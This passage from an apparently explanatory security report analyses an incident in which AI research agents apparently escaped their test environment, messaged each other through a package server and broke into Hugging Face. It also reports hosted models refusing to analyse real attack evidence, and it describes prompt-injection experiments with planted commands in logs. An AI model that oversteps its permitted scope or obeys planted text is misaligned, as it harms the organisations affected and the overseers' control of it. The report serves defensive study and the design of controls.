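The disclosure gives no error rate for the AI's reconstruction. A team could estimate one by having an analyst check 300 randomly chosen actions without seeing the AI's interpretation. If the AI had misread none of them, the team could be 95% confident that it had misread fewer than 1% overall. That would still allow for up to about 176 mistakes among 17,613 actions. Because a single missed credential can let an intruder return, people should check every action that involves a credential.

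### Why hosted models refused the evidence

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models hosted by their providers. The analysis meant submitting many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and reports that they treated analysing an attack the same as launching one.

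A responder who asks what a piece of malicious code does and how to unscramble it may send exactly the same text as an attacker whose stolen tool has stopped working, so the provider can't tell from the text who sent it. If writing "I am investigating an incident" were enough to lift the block, attackers would write it too.

Models rarely refused questions in the Splunk benchmark, but the questions were about an old, staged attack, so the result is a poor guide to how often models will refuse requests containing fresh malicious code during a real incident. The Hugging Face case shows that refusals can stop forensic work, but not how often they do, because the company's disclosure doesn't give the number of blocked requests.

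SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that teams shouldn't assume their response tools will work on real attacker material. Testing an AI tool only on summaries and harmless samples doesn't show whether it can handle that material, which is where AI tools failed in this incident.

### Moving the work to GLM-5.2

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers, where no outside provider could block a request. The model decoded the scrambled data and helped build the interface the team used to read the agents' actions.

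Some news reports gave the model a larger role than Hugging Face did. The headline of Shen (2026), *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, credits it with containing the attack (Zhipu is another name for the model's developer). Hugging Face describes using the model only for forensic work, and doesn't attribute any of the containment steps it lists, such as closing the entry points and replacing credentials, to an AI model.

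Running the model in-house also protected confidential data. The logs referred to stolen credentials, some of which might still have worked, and sending the logs to a provider would have put another copy outside the company's control. Hugging Face states that neither the attacker data nor the credentials left its environment. That can only be true of the work on GLM-5.2, because the earlier requests had to reach the commercial providers before their safeguards could block them. A team that wants this protection has to use a local model from the start, or at least remove the credentials before trying a hosted one.

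Few companies could make the same switch in the middle of an attack. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. At 16 bits per parameter, the model alone would take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory. Hugging Face used a compressed version that stores most parameters in four bits and takes up roughly 400 gigabytes. Compression can make a model less accurate, and the disclosure doesn't compare the two versions.

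Hugging Face also has staff whose job is to run large models. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a company with little hardware could manage with a 27-billion-parameter model. Nobody has tested that on this case. The small models in ALERT-BENCH ranged from very good to almost useless, so we can't tell from size alone whether such a model would be adequate.

### The case for safeguards and vetted access

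Hugging Face says its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The attack is evidence in their favour, since OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. OpenAI reports that its production filters would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, it gave a model the instructions and surrounding software from one of its products, and the model's tendency to break into systems outside its task fell to less than 1% of the earlier level.

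The second result is impressive, but it only weakly supports the kind of block that Hugging Face ran into. Instructions to stay within bounds restrain an agent that is carrying out a task, and they needn't stop a responder from asking what a malicious file does. The filters catch both the agent and the responder, and OpenAI doesn't report how many legitimate requests they would have blocked along with the attacks.

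An attacker whose request is blocked by the filters can switch to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did. The filters protect the public mainly to the extent that hosted models are better at attacking than any model an attacker can download. They may still be worthwhile, because even a small advantage in the best models could decide whether an attack on a well-defended company succeeds. But as that advantage shrinks, the filters hinder attackers less while still hindering defenders.

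Providers have tried to reduce that problem by giving vetted defenders more freedom. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* mentions two such programmes: OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, part of its Daybreak initiative, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Both companies reserve their most capable cyber models for programme members. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said it planned to expand access through Daybreak, with less restrictive safeguards on cyber work. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests.

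Vetted access helps only a team that has it before the attack. Even then, the team has to send its evidence to an outside company, and it may be unable to log in if the intruder has taken over its accounts. Vetted access also doesn't guarantee that a model will accept a particular file. A team can test this in an afternoon by submitting malicious code from an old incident, preferably before an attack.

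### OpenAI's warnings before July 19

OpenAI had signs of trouble weeks before Hugging Face did. The agents got software packages from a server, which they had been using to leave each other messages and later to reach the internet.

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | A team sees an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access | |
| June 27 | An alert reveals a scan of the research network; the test continues | |
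| July 5 | Responders find that someone has taken over the package server, and shut it down | |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume | |
| July 11 | | Agents break in |
| July 13 | | The recorded attack ends |
| July 16 | | The company discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | A new alert starts an investigation | |
| July 20 | Responders find stolen Hugging Face credentials | The company confirms it has already replaced two of them |

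The alert on June 27 was accurate, and the responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI doesn't explain their reasoning, but a plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. An analyst who knows the source of an alert can easily mistake that for proof that the activity is harmless. The important question in this case was whether the agents had left the area in which they were allowed to hack.

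On July 5, OpenAI responded more firmly by taking the server offline, preserving its storage and revoking the agents' credentials. Over two days, it also blocked the weaknesses it had found. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know how important the message board was. The tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again through another weakness. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs could have prompted it to respond sooner.

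The alert on July 19 concerned unusual activity by accounts connected to the package server. The agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems triggered it, six days after the recorded intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. Nobody yet suspected a link between the alert and the intrusion. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its data.

An ordinary comparison of evidence revealed the link on July 20. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server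 and the same outside storage account. Each company held only part of the evidence, so AI analysis within either one could not have established the link.

Early on July 20, OpenAI's responders shut down six program environments that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. Later that day they blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research environment's outbound network access. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, but found another version from the same family still running on July 29.

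### What outsiders can confirm

Most of what is known about the case comes from Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face promotes open-weight models, and the main lesson it drew is that defenders should have one ready. OpenAI benefits if readers believe its commercial products are safer than the models in the test. These interests do not make the accounts false, and each company reported embarrassing failures. Their separately collected records also agree on the credentials and the storage account.

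Some outside evidence comes from the security company HiddenLayer, which had been monitoring public repositories for threats and found two where the agents had stored files. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, HiddenLayer recovered 510 of the 544 items it catalogued, including the agents' tools and some of the stolen files. The items were uploaded over less than nine hours of an operation that lasted about 108 hours, so they can confirm details of the busiest day but not the full extent of the damage.

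OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess its models' behaviour. Those reviews can strengthen the account of the attack, but they weren't designed to test how well Hugging Face's AI tools performed. In noze's assessment, an independent forensic investigation of the intrusion was still missing when the *Anatomy* appeared.

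No comparison shows how the response would have gone without AI. Conventional detection rules might have linked the same signals, and experienced analysts might have decoded the data with a short script once they recognised the pattern. Researchers could use the recovered logs in an experiment, randomly assigning teams to reconstruct the attack with or without a language model and comparing how long they take and how many stolen credentials they find. To test the detection, they could replay the weekend's telemetry through the SIEM's rules alone and see when the first serious alert would have appeared.

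### The post-mortem's advice

SANS and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a post-mortem for heads of security, and Hugging Face's team reviewed it. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, summarises it on the SANS website and asks readers to discount his enthusiasm because of his role.

The post-mortem advises teams to test an open-weight model suited to security work before they need it. Lee warns that "an exception process is not a fallback", meaning that asking a provider to lift a block doesn't help while the intruder is still active. The test should use the hardware that would be available during an attack and real malicious files that the team already understands. It should record refusals as well as wrong answers, since an open-weight model can refuse too. Noze adds that the response plan should name the model, so that nobody has to choose one during the incident.

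A second recommendation is to plant decoys, such as fake accounts and passwords that no employee has reason to use. The agents' early probing produced signals that were each too weak to escalate. But an attempt to use a decoy password is strong evidence by itself, because harmless activity would almost never cause it.

On July 10, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and checked whether they allowed changes to the site. If one of them had been a decoy, that check could have raised an alarm a day before the break-in. Lee argues that agents can't easily tell decoys from real credentials, but he cites no test of this in his summary. Attackers may also get better at spotting decoys. The defender's own AI agents may set off a decoy by accident while searching for threats, so the alert has to show who used it.

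The post-mortem also warns about false artefacts, evidence that looks like part of an attack but isn't. The agents left long passages of their reasoning and scattered pieces of benchmark code. Responders couldn't tell some of this code from real rootkits, which are malicious programs that hide deep inside a computer. An AI model that summarises such material may report an agent's mistaken belief as fact, or treat a harmless test file as evidence of a second intrusion.

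Hugging Face therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Rebuilding can be safer than inspecting every machine, even when the inspections are good. Suppose a team inspects 100 suspicious servers and each still has an independent 1% chance of hiding a rootkit. The chance that at least one rootkit remains is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Rebuilding all 100 avoids that risk if the copies are clean, though the team should first save the disks it needs as evidence.

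Rebuilding a system doesn't keep out an intruder who still has working keys. On July 19, agents in a separate OpenAI test found key material and code that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server's storage. They used it to become administrators without repeating the original break-in.

Lee's summary also calls for every AI agent to have a named human owner, and for someone to be authorized in advance to shut it down. Lack of authority may not have been the problem at OpenAI on June 27, since the staff on call considered the case and let the test continue. If OpenAI had had a rule that any test stops as soon as its agents scan the internal network, they would not have had that choice.

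## Limits on the tools a defensive agent may use

Attackers write part of what a security agent reads, because logs record what they type and send. In an April 2026 test, text planted in logs led seven of eight AI models to request a command the attacker chose in at least some trials. Telling the models to report findings without fixing anything cut the rate of these requests to about 2% or less for all but one model. A tool boundary gives firmer protection because software outside the model enforces it, limiting the agent's tool calls even if the model has obeyed the attacker.

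### How an attacker's text reaches the agent

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in material that an AI model will read as data. Instructions hidden in a web page reach an agent only if it opens the page, but a SOC automatically collects text that attackers can write. For example, some systems log the user name from every failed login, so someone without an account can add text to the evidence.

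In the clerk's case, the thief wrote the message to the personnel department, the inbox rule and the label that identifies the thief's program. Microsoft's servers recorded the time, the session ID and the IP address. The thief can change the address by renting another server but can't write arbitrary text in that field, so it is safer to act on the address than on the message.

### Planted commands in cloud logs

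In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested agents that read cloud logs and repair faults. Shah works for Amazon but did the study independently. The agents had three tools for reading records and two that accepted any command. Shah's software intercepted the commands, so none of them ran.

The test used 32 hostile logs and 10 harmless ones, and each model read every log five times under each of three instructions. The first instruction allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems, the second told it only to report, and the third told it to apply fixes directly. The table gives the share of trials in which each model requested the planted command or any dangerous command. The middle three columns are from trials under the first instruction.

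| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, harmless logs | Planted command, told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 99% | 44% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 88% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 63% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33% | 41% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 16% | 58% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 16% | 18% | 0.6% |
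| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised an attack in 72% of the trials and never requested the planted command. But it requested other dangerous commands in 19% of the trials, compared with none on harmless logs, so the hostile text probably still affected what it did. Claude Opus 4.6 requested dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on hostile ones, so an agent like that needs limits even if nobody attacks it.

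Shah also tried four filters meant to detect planted instructions. Google's filter detected none of the 32, while Microsoft's and an open-source one detected one each. Amazon's doesn't inspect the results of tool calls. The filters detected the same texts when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log.

These rates are probably higher than a SOC would see, because few companies would give an agent a tool that accepts any command. Shah also classified commands as dangerous or safe using simple text patterns that nobody had validated. The 160 hostile trials per model came from only 32 texts, so they provide less evidence than 160 different attacks would.

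### Planted text in verdicts and summaries

An agent without tools can still mislead an analyst. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this in *Poisoning the Watchtower* using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model read artificial log entries one at a time and had to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response.

The two researchers combined these three tasks with four kinds of planted text and four levels of defence, giving 48 conditions. Each condition had 200 log entries, of which 120 were malicious and contained planted text. The simplest defence marked every field as untrusted data. The second also filtered out suspicious wording, and the third combined the marking with a short list of permitted answers.

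On average, the planted text succeeded in 26.6% of cases without a defence, 17.3% with marked fields, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with fixed answers. These averages make the model look safer than it was, because one kind of planted text never worked and another rarely did. An attacker would choose the most effective kind for the task, which succeeded as follows:

| Defence | Attack classified as harmless | Misleading summary | Advice to do nothing |
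|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Marked fields | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marked fields and filter | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marked fields and fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Fixed answers did best on average but no better than the filter against the strongest text. Most misleading summaries left out the attack or played it down without calling it harmless, so searching summaries for the word "benign" would miss them.

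GPT-4o mini was already old when the study appeared, and Shah's results show how much models differ, so these percentages don't apply to a current SOC agent. An agent that can search other logs might also find evidence that contradicts the planted text. Such results also go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, based on earlier research, predicted that blunt orders would fool an undefended classifier 92% of the time, but they never worked on the real model.

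Limits on an agent's tools can't prevent a misleading summary, but a company can restrict closing an alert like any other action. Pandey and Bhujang want the model to cite the fields that support its verdict when it judges an alert harmless. Software could then reject a verdict based only on text the attacker may have written, and pass the alert to an analyst.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a boundary

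The instruction to report without fixing anything worked well for seven of Shah's eight models and is easy to add, so it is worth including in every investigating agent's prompt. But the model also reads the attacker's text and may follow that instead.

Even a low failure rate is a problem if the attacker can try again. Suppose planted text succeeds 2% of the time and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, which may take no more than 100 failed logins. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

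1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Prompts can also have unexpected effects. Six of Shah's texts were written to make the agent run the attacker's code. Llama 3.3 70B requested to run it in 29 of 30 trials when the prompt allowed it to make fixes, but in only 19 of 30 when the prompt ordered it to make them.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on how to control what agents may do. In their view, a model should only propose tool calls, and separate software should decide whether to carry them out. They accept that training models to resist planted instructions helps, because the software then has fewer bad requests to stop.

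In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to summarise the week's meetings. Text in a calendar invitation leads the agent to request the user's salary and then to email it to an outside address. The software refuses both requests without having to recognise the invitation as an attack, because the user gave the agent permission only to read the calendar and because the requests stem from untrusted text.

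A limit enforced by software is easier to test than one written in a prompt. To be 95% confident that planted text overrides the prompt less than 0.1% of the time, a team would need about 3,000 independent trials without a single success, and it would have to repeat them for each new model. A tester can check a software limit by sending forbidden requests directly to the software. If it correctly refuses a request to delete a log, that result holds for any model that sends the same request.

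The check has to cover every route to a system. Software running beside the agent can compare a request with the case, which concerns the clerk, but it can't stop a call that bypasses it. Microsoft's server receives every request to revoke a session in its cloud, but without information about which case the request belongs to. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in both places.

### An identity for each agent and a credential for each case

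An agent that works under an analyst's account can do whatever the analyst can, and the logs may not show which of them acted. If the team suspects the agent and locks the account, it locks out the analyst too. Each agent therefore needs its own identity. A team can also use one agent to investigate and another to contain attacks, so that someone who takes over the investigating agent's account can't use it to lock anyone out.

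The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide warns against access keys that never change or that several agents share. Anyone who steals such a key can act under a trusted name, and the resulting records look legitimate.

The agent's identity establishes who is requesting access, but the agent also needs a credential to open a log. That credential should be short-lived and cover only one case. When the clerk's alert arrives, the agent could prove its identity to a credential service and receive a token that gives it access to her sign-in, Graph and mailbox records for 30 minutes. Its permanent identity would give it access only to the credential service.

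Software should check the agent's permission at every call. The joint guide describes a customer support agent that got broad access when it started and was never checked again. After an attacker compromised one of its components, the old permission still gave access to sensitive account functions. In the clerk's case, the token should stop working as soon as the analyst closes the case, even if it has 20 minutes left.

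Limiting an agent's access to the case it is working on is hard because OAuth, the usual standard for giving software access to someone's data, describes permissions in terms such as "read files" and doesn't record which case they are for. A company may therefore have to build a gateway between the agent and the company's mail system that checks each request against the open case. Short-lived credentials can't prevent quick misuse, since 30 minutes is long enough to copy a mailbox.

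### Tools, arguments and network access

The safest tools each do one thing. An agent with a tool that only lists a user's sign-ins can do much less damage than one with a command line, where the permission that lets it read a log may also let it delete the log or download a program. The team should keep a fixed list of tools and approve every change to it, including changes to a tool's description. The model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so an attacker who can edit a description can influence the agent.

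The software then checks each tool call's arguments, the details the model fills in. A request to revoke sessions might have to name an account in the current case. A log search might have to be read-only and cover no more than 30 days.

The joint guide gives an example of what can happen without such checks. A company lets an agent install security updates and gives it permission to write almost anywhere on its computers. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The employee wasn't allowed to delete the logs but could get the agent to do it. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. A tool that can only install signed updates could not have carried out the second request, whoever made it.

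If the agent wrongly lists a supplier's address as the attacker's, the address will still pass the software's argument checks because it is properly formatted and belongs to the case. Agents often made this kind of mistake in the LEGION benchmark, so argument checks alone don't make automatic blocking safe.

Network limits control where the agent's computer can connect. An investigating agent may need only the SIEM, the ticket system and the model, and restricting it to those leaves it no direct way to send stolen data to an attacker. But every permitted service is a possible way out, as the package server was for OpenAI's agents, so a team has to secure those services too.

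Two permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination. Suppose an agent may read a clerk's mail and submit suspicious files to a public malware scanner. If it submits a payroll attachment, it publishes her colleagues' salaries. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in their sources that limits how information may be combined according to the task. A company can apply a cruder rule that blocks all outside uploads for the rest of a case once the agent has read confidential mail.

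### Caps on the number of actions

A cap limits the damage when every other check has failed. If an agent may isolate k laptops an hour, each wrong isolation costs C, and a person notices the problem after t hours, then:

maximum cost = k × t × C

An agent capped at isolating five laptops an hour can isolate at most ten during a two-hour delay, which would cost $2,000 at $200 a laptop. Without a cap, an agent that isolated all 2,000 of a company's laptops would cost it $400,000.

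An hourly cap on how many laptops can be isolated has to cover all agents together. Otherwise, 20 copies of an agent, each with a cap of five, could isolate 100 laptops in an hour. The count must also persist after a restart, and the agent must not be able to change it.

An attacker might use up the cap by making five unimportant laptops look infected before attacking a sixth. When the agent reaches its cap, the software should therefore page a person and queue the remaining requests by urgency. A SOC can also cap searches, model costs and the number of mailboxes an agent opens. These caps can stop an investigation partway, so the software should mark the case as unfinished to keep anyone from assuming it is harmless.

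### What an approver needs to see

An approval gate holds a tool call until an authorised person allows it. A prompt that reads only "Allow this action?" gives that person little basis for a decision. Surapani and colleagues propose showing the exact action, its target, the data involved and the sources that influenced the request. The person could then approve the request once, narrow it, edit it or refuse it.

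In the clerk's case, a useful request would propose revoking all sessions on her account, list the two sign-in records with their times and addresses, and warn that she will have to log in again. The gate's software should fetch the records directly from the log. If it showed only the agent's summary, the approver might be reading the attacker's version of events. Summaries were the easiest output to manipulate in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment.

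Each approval should apply to one tool call with fixed arguments and expire after a few minutes. If the agent changes the account name, it needs a new approval. The software also has to confirm the approver's identity through a channel that the attacker doesn't control. If the request goes to a mailbox the attacker has taken over, for example, the attacker can approve or reject the response.

### Expiry, rollback and the emergency stop

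Some containment actions can expire automatically. For example, software can reconnect an isolated laptop after four hours unless someone extends the isolation, so a mistake doesn't leave an employee's laptop disconnected all weekend. Because the timer would also reconnect an infected laptop, the software should page an analyst before time runs out and automatically reconnect only laptops with no confirmed attack.

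Before the agent changes a setting, the software saves a copy so that the change can be rolled back. Disabling the thief's inbox rule is better than deleting it because it stops the rule just as well and preserves the evidence. Some actions, such as revoking a session, can't be rolled back, but the clerk can start a new session by logging in again.

Undoing an action may be as dangerous as taking it. If an attacker plants text that convinces an agent that a machine was isolated by mistake, the agent may reconnect it and let the attacker back in. Releasing a machine from isolation should therefore need its own permission, and usually an analyst's approval.

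An emergency stop must work without the agent's cooperation. It revokes the agent's credentials, rejects new tool calls, cancels pending ones and shuts down the agent's program. It also has to cover anything the agent has created, such as other agents or accounts. A team that doesn't know where all its agents run can't be sure it has stopped them, as OpenAI's late discovery of a second model after the Hugging Face attack shows.

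Stopping a defensive agent may also interrupt a response halfway. The stop should leave systems already isolated as they are and give the analyst a list of finished and unfinished steps. An attacker may want to trigger a stop, so a few tested playbooks should keep running without the agent.

### Permissions in the stolen-token case

The following permissions apply these limits to the clerk's case. They are examples, and a company would adjust them to its own costs and staffing.

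| Action | Reversibility | Reach | Permission | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Nothing to restore, but a leak is permanent | Her records, plus a company-wide search for the thief's address | Automatic and read-only while the case is open | None |
| Query mail | Same as for logs | One mailbox | Automatic for inbox rules, senders and times; approval for message text | Analyst on duty |
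| Close an alert | An analyst can reopen it while the logs exist | One alert, but perhaps the only trace of an attack | Automatic if reliable fields support the verdict | None, but analysts check a sample |
| Revoke a session | She can log in again | One employee | Automatic if the sign-in log confirms the theft, up to a cap | None below the cap |
| Isolate a laptop | Minutes to reconnect | One employee, or more if the laptop runs a shared service | Automatic up to a cap, except for listed machines | Analyst on duty for exceptions and releases |
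| Disable an administrator | Quick to restore, but urgent work may stop | Possibly the whole company | Proposal only | Incident lead and a second administrator |
| Change a detection rule | The old version can return, but missed attacks stay missed | Every future alert from the rule | Draft only, followed by the usual tests and release | Detection engineer |
| Delete data | Often impossible | Evidence, or a service that many people use | No tool | Not available to the agent |

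An action can be permitted and still not help. The thief is using a copy of the clerk's session on another computer, so isolating her laptop would interrupt her work and leave the thief in her mailbox. Revoking her sessions is the right first step.

Disabling an administrator's account needs approval from two people other than that administrator, because a mistake could lock out someone who is fighting the attack. If nobody answers, the agent could take a smaller step that the company has approved in advance, such as revoking the administrator's sessions. How long it should wait depends on how much harm acting or waiting could do, as in the earlier calculation of when to act before approval.

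Surapani and colleagues place deletions among the actions that a person should approve. Giving a SOC agent no deletion tool is safer. Investigations rarely require deleting anything, and a mistaken approval could destroy the only record of an attack. If responders have to wipe a server, they can do it themselves.

They also suggest that an agent that has read untrusted text should lose its permission to make changes until something outside the model authorises it again. A SOC agent reads such text almost from its first search, so this rule would block nearly all its automatic responses if only a person could restore permission. A small program can authorise some of them. Before it revokes the clerk's sessions, it checks the sign-in and Graph logs to confirm that someone used the same session ID from two networks. An attacker can't produce those records just by writing persuasive text, but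 the clerk could produce them by switching on a VPN, so the program also needs a list of known networks and a cap on revocations.

### Official guidance and sensitive work

The May 2026 joint guide advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, this rules out much of a SOC agent's work, because security logs and employees' mail are sensitive.

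Other official documents assume that companies will use agents for security. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists agents that recommend or take security actions as a possible use and notes that the sensitivity of security data raises the risk. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) states in a notice on the Hugging Face intrusion that agents could become a powerful aid to defenders. It recommends that companies start with lower-risk uses, keep human approval for high-impact actions, and increase an agent's autonomy only as their confidence grows.

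A SOC could reconcile this advice by judging each action separately. It could begin by giving the agent read-only access to logs that contain no message text, then allow it to revoke individual sessions, and let only people act on administrators' accounts. But the documents don't classify SOC actions by risk, so each company has to decide for itself which actions to allow and record its reasons.

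NIST's draft is also unfinished. Booth and colleagues ask the public how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, how to tie its actions to a person's approval, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on the results planned for November 10. Galluzzo is one of the draft's four authors.

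### Delay, approval fatigue and agents that can't investigate

Every approval gives the attacker more time, which is the main reason to let the agent revoke a single employee's session without asking.

Approvals also take analysts' time. If the agent in the example SOC needed approval to isolate a laptop for each of its 219 daily escalations, and each decision took five minutes, analysts would spend more than 18 hours a day on approvals. They would probably start to approve requests without reading them. Surapani and colleagues warn of this approval fatigue but cite no measurement of it. The closest evidence in security work is Microsoft's phishing trial, where analysts often accepted false "harmless" labels. But each analyst saw only 25 emails, too few to show what happens after hundreds of requests.

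Requiring human approval for fewer actions may therefore give better protection. If the SOC requires it only for actions that affect shared systems or administrators, analysts might get five requests a day and could spend 15 minutes on each, or 75 minutes in total. The remaining actions would be subject only to caps and automatic checks, and some of those actions would be wrong.

Limits on reading create a different problem, because an agent that can open only the clerk's records will never find a second victim. A search tool could look for the thief's address across the whole company but return only account names and times. If the search found another account, the agent could request a credential for it, and software could issue the credential automatically after confirming the match.

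Before a company introduces these limits, it can estimate how often they would block records the agent needs. It could take 100 closed cases, list the records analysts used in each, and count the cases that needed a record the agent wouldn't be able to open. The team could then give the agent access to a missing log or send similar cases to a person. Surapani and colleagues similarly argue that tests of access limits should count wrongly refused requests, delays and the work for users, as well as the attacks the limits stop.

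A defensive agent's read access needs limits because the harm from a leak depends on what the agent can read. An agent that can read everything but change nothing can't lock anyone out, but an attacker who takes control of it can search every log and mailbox in the company. The limits on reading can still be looser than the limits on making changes.

### Tested measures and older principles

The evidence for these measures differs widely:

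| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Telling the agent only to report | Shah's test with eight models |
| Marked fields, filtered text and fixed answers | Pandey and Bhujang's test with one older model |
| Filters that look for planted instructions | Shah's test, in which none found more than one of 32 |
| Limits on tools and arguments for each step | Research prototypes, at least one tested on general agent tasks |
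| Tracking which text influenced a tool call | Research prototypes with published tests |
| Separate identities, short-lived credentials and isolated computers | Routine use with ordinary software |
| Approval gates, caps, rollback and emergency stops | Mainly security principles and experience with other automation |

Some research prototypes go further than the defences in the two log experiments. Surapani and colleagues describe CaMeL, which works out the steps of a task from the user's request alone, so text that the agent reads later can't add a step. This suits a fixed task, such as collecting the sign-ins for one account, but is less suited to an open investigation, because the agent has to choose its next search from what it has just read.

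*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in 50 papers on agent security and related engineering. Researchers have studied attacks and built benchmarks in some depth, but have done much less work on how to run agents safely and withdraw their access. Only two of the papers were mainly about operations, and 37 were preprints.

The lack of experiments matters less for limits that software enforces. Saltzer and Schroeder set out two of the underlying principles in 1975: give a program only the access it needs, and check every request. An agent without access to delete data can't delete it, and a team can confirm this by trying, without experimenting on a language model. The same is true of a cap or an expired credential, as long as the software works.

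Approval gates are different because they depend on how people behave. A SOC could test its own gate by mixing 20 faulty requests a month, such as one to disable the wrong account, with the real ones and blocking the faulty ones from running even if approved. If analysts approve five of the 20, the gate is letting through a quarter of the mistakes it should catch.

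## Audit trails for defensive agents

An audit trail is a record that lets other people reconstruct what an agent saw, did and had permission to do. A team needs one to find out why an agent locked out the wrong employee, and to check the thousands of alerts an agent closes without human review. Making a trail hard to alter takes little computing time. In *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), writing one tamper-evident record took about 48 microseconds. Making sure that no record is missing is much harder, and even a complete trail doesn't show by itself that a closed alert was a real attack.

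### Five questions about a case

A case reviewer wants to know what the agent saw, what it did, under whose authority it acted, what changed as a result, and whether another person can check the conclusion. A list of tool calls shows only what the agent did. Chen and colleagues describe a developer who asks an agent to summarise fault reports for a software project. One report contains hidden instructions, and the agent reads the developer's cloud credentials, sends them to an outsider and deletes the project's history. The log contains only tool calls that look legitimate. Without the text the agent read, an investigator can't tell whether this was an attack or a strange mistake by the agent.

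### The record of one revoked session

In the stolen-token case, the detection rule raises its alert at 09:05 and the agent revokes the clerk's sessions a minute later. A complete record of that action could look like this (all values are invented, and the long hashes are shortened):

```yaml
record: 1184
time: 2026-10-06 09:06:12 UTC
case: SOC-4127
agent: containment-agent 3.2
model: example-model-2026-08
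prompt: containment-prompt 14
requested_by: investigation-agent 5.0, record 7731
evidence:
  - sign-in log, entry 88213, copy 5b1e...
  - Graph log, entry 90477, copy c90a...
tool_call:
  tool: revoke_sessions
  account: user-2291
  scope: all sessions
policy:
  version: 9
  decision: allow
  rule: one employee, theft confirmed in both logs
  cap: 2 of 5 revocations used this hour
approver: none needed; head of SOC approved policy 9 on 2026-09-14
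result:
  response: accepted at 09:06:13
  remaining_access: old access token expires at 10:02
rollback: not possible; new login under procedure R-3
stated_reason: Same session used from two networks within two minutes
previous_hash: 41d7...
hash: e2a6...
```

Software outside the model writes the record. It should store each request before the call runs and add the result as a second entry, so that a crash during the call still leaves a record of the request. It should also record refused requests, because a run of refusals may be the first sign that an agent is following an attacker's instructions.

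The evidence lines point to stored copies of search results because the SIEM may delete logs after 90 days, and because the same search can return different results once late entries arrive. Each copy should contain exactly what the model received. If a search returns 4,000 rows and the software passes on only the first 200, a reviewer who sees all 4,000 may conclude that the model overlooked a row it never received.

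If the audit trail includes version numbers, a team can find every decision that one mistake affected. For example, if prompt version 14 wrongly listed a hosting company as a trusted VPN, a single query finds all the alerts that agents closed under that prompt.

The policy allowed this revocation without approval, so the record names the person who approved the policy. When someone approves a single action, the record should include their identity, the time and the exact text on the approval screen. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to that one action. The recorded result must also include more than the server's reply, because Microsoft's cloud accepted the request at 09:06 but the thief can use the old access token until 10:02.

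When an agent closes an alert, the record should be equally full, listing every search, how many entries it returned and whether it failed. In ALERT-BENCH, agents often dismissed real attacks after searches that found nothing. A reviewer who saw only the verdict "harmless" could not tell that the searches had found nothing.

### What a stated reason can show

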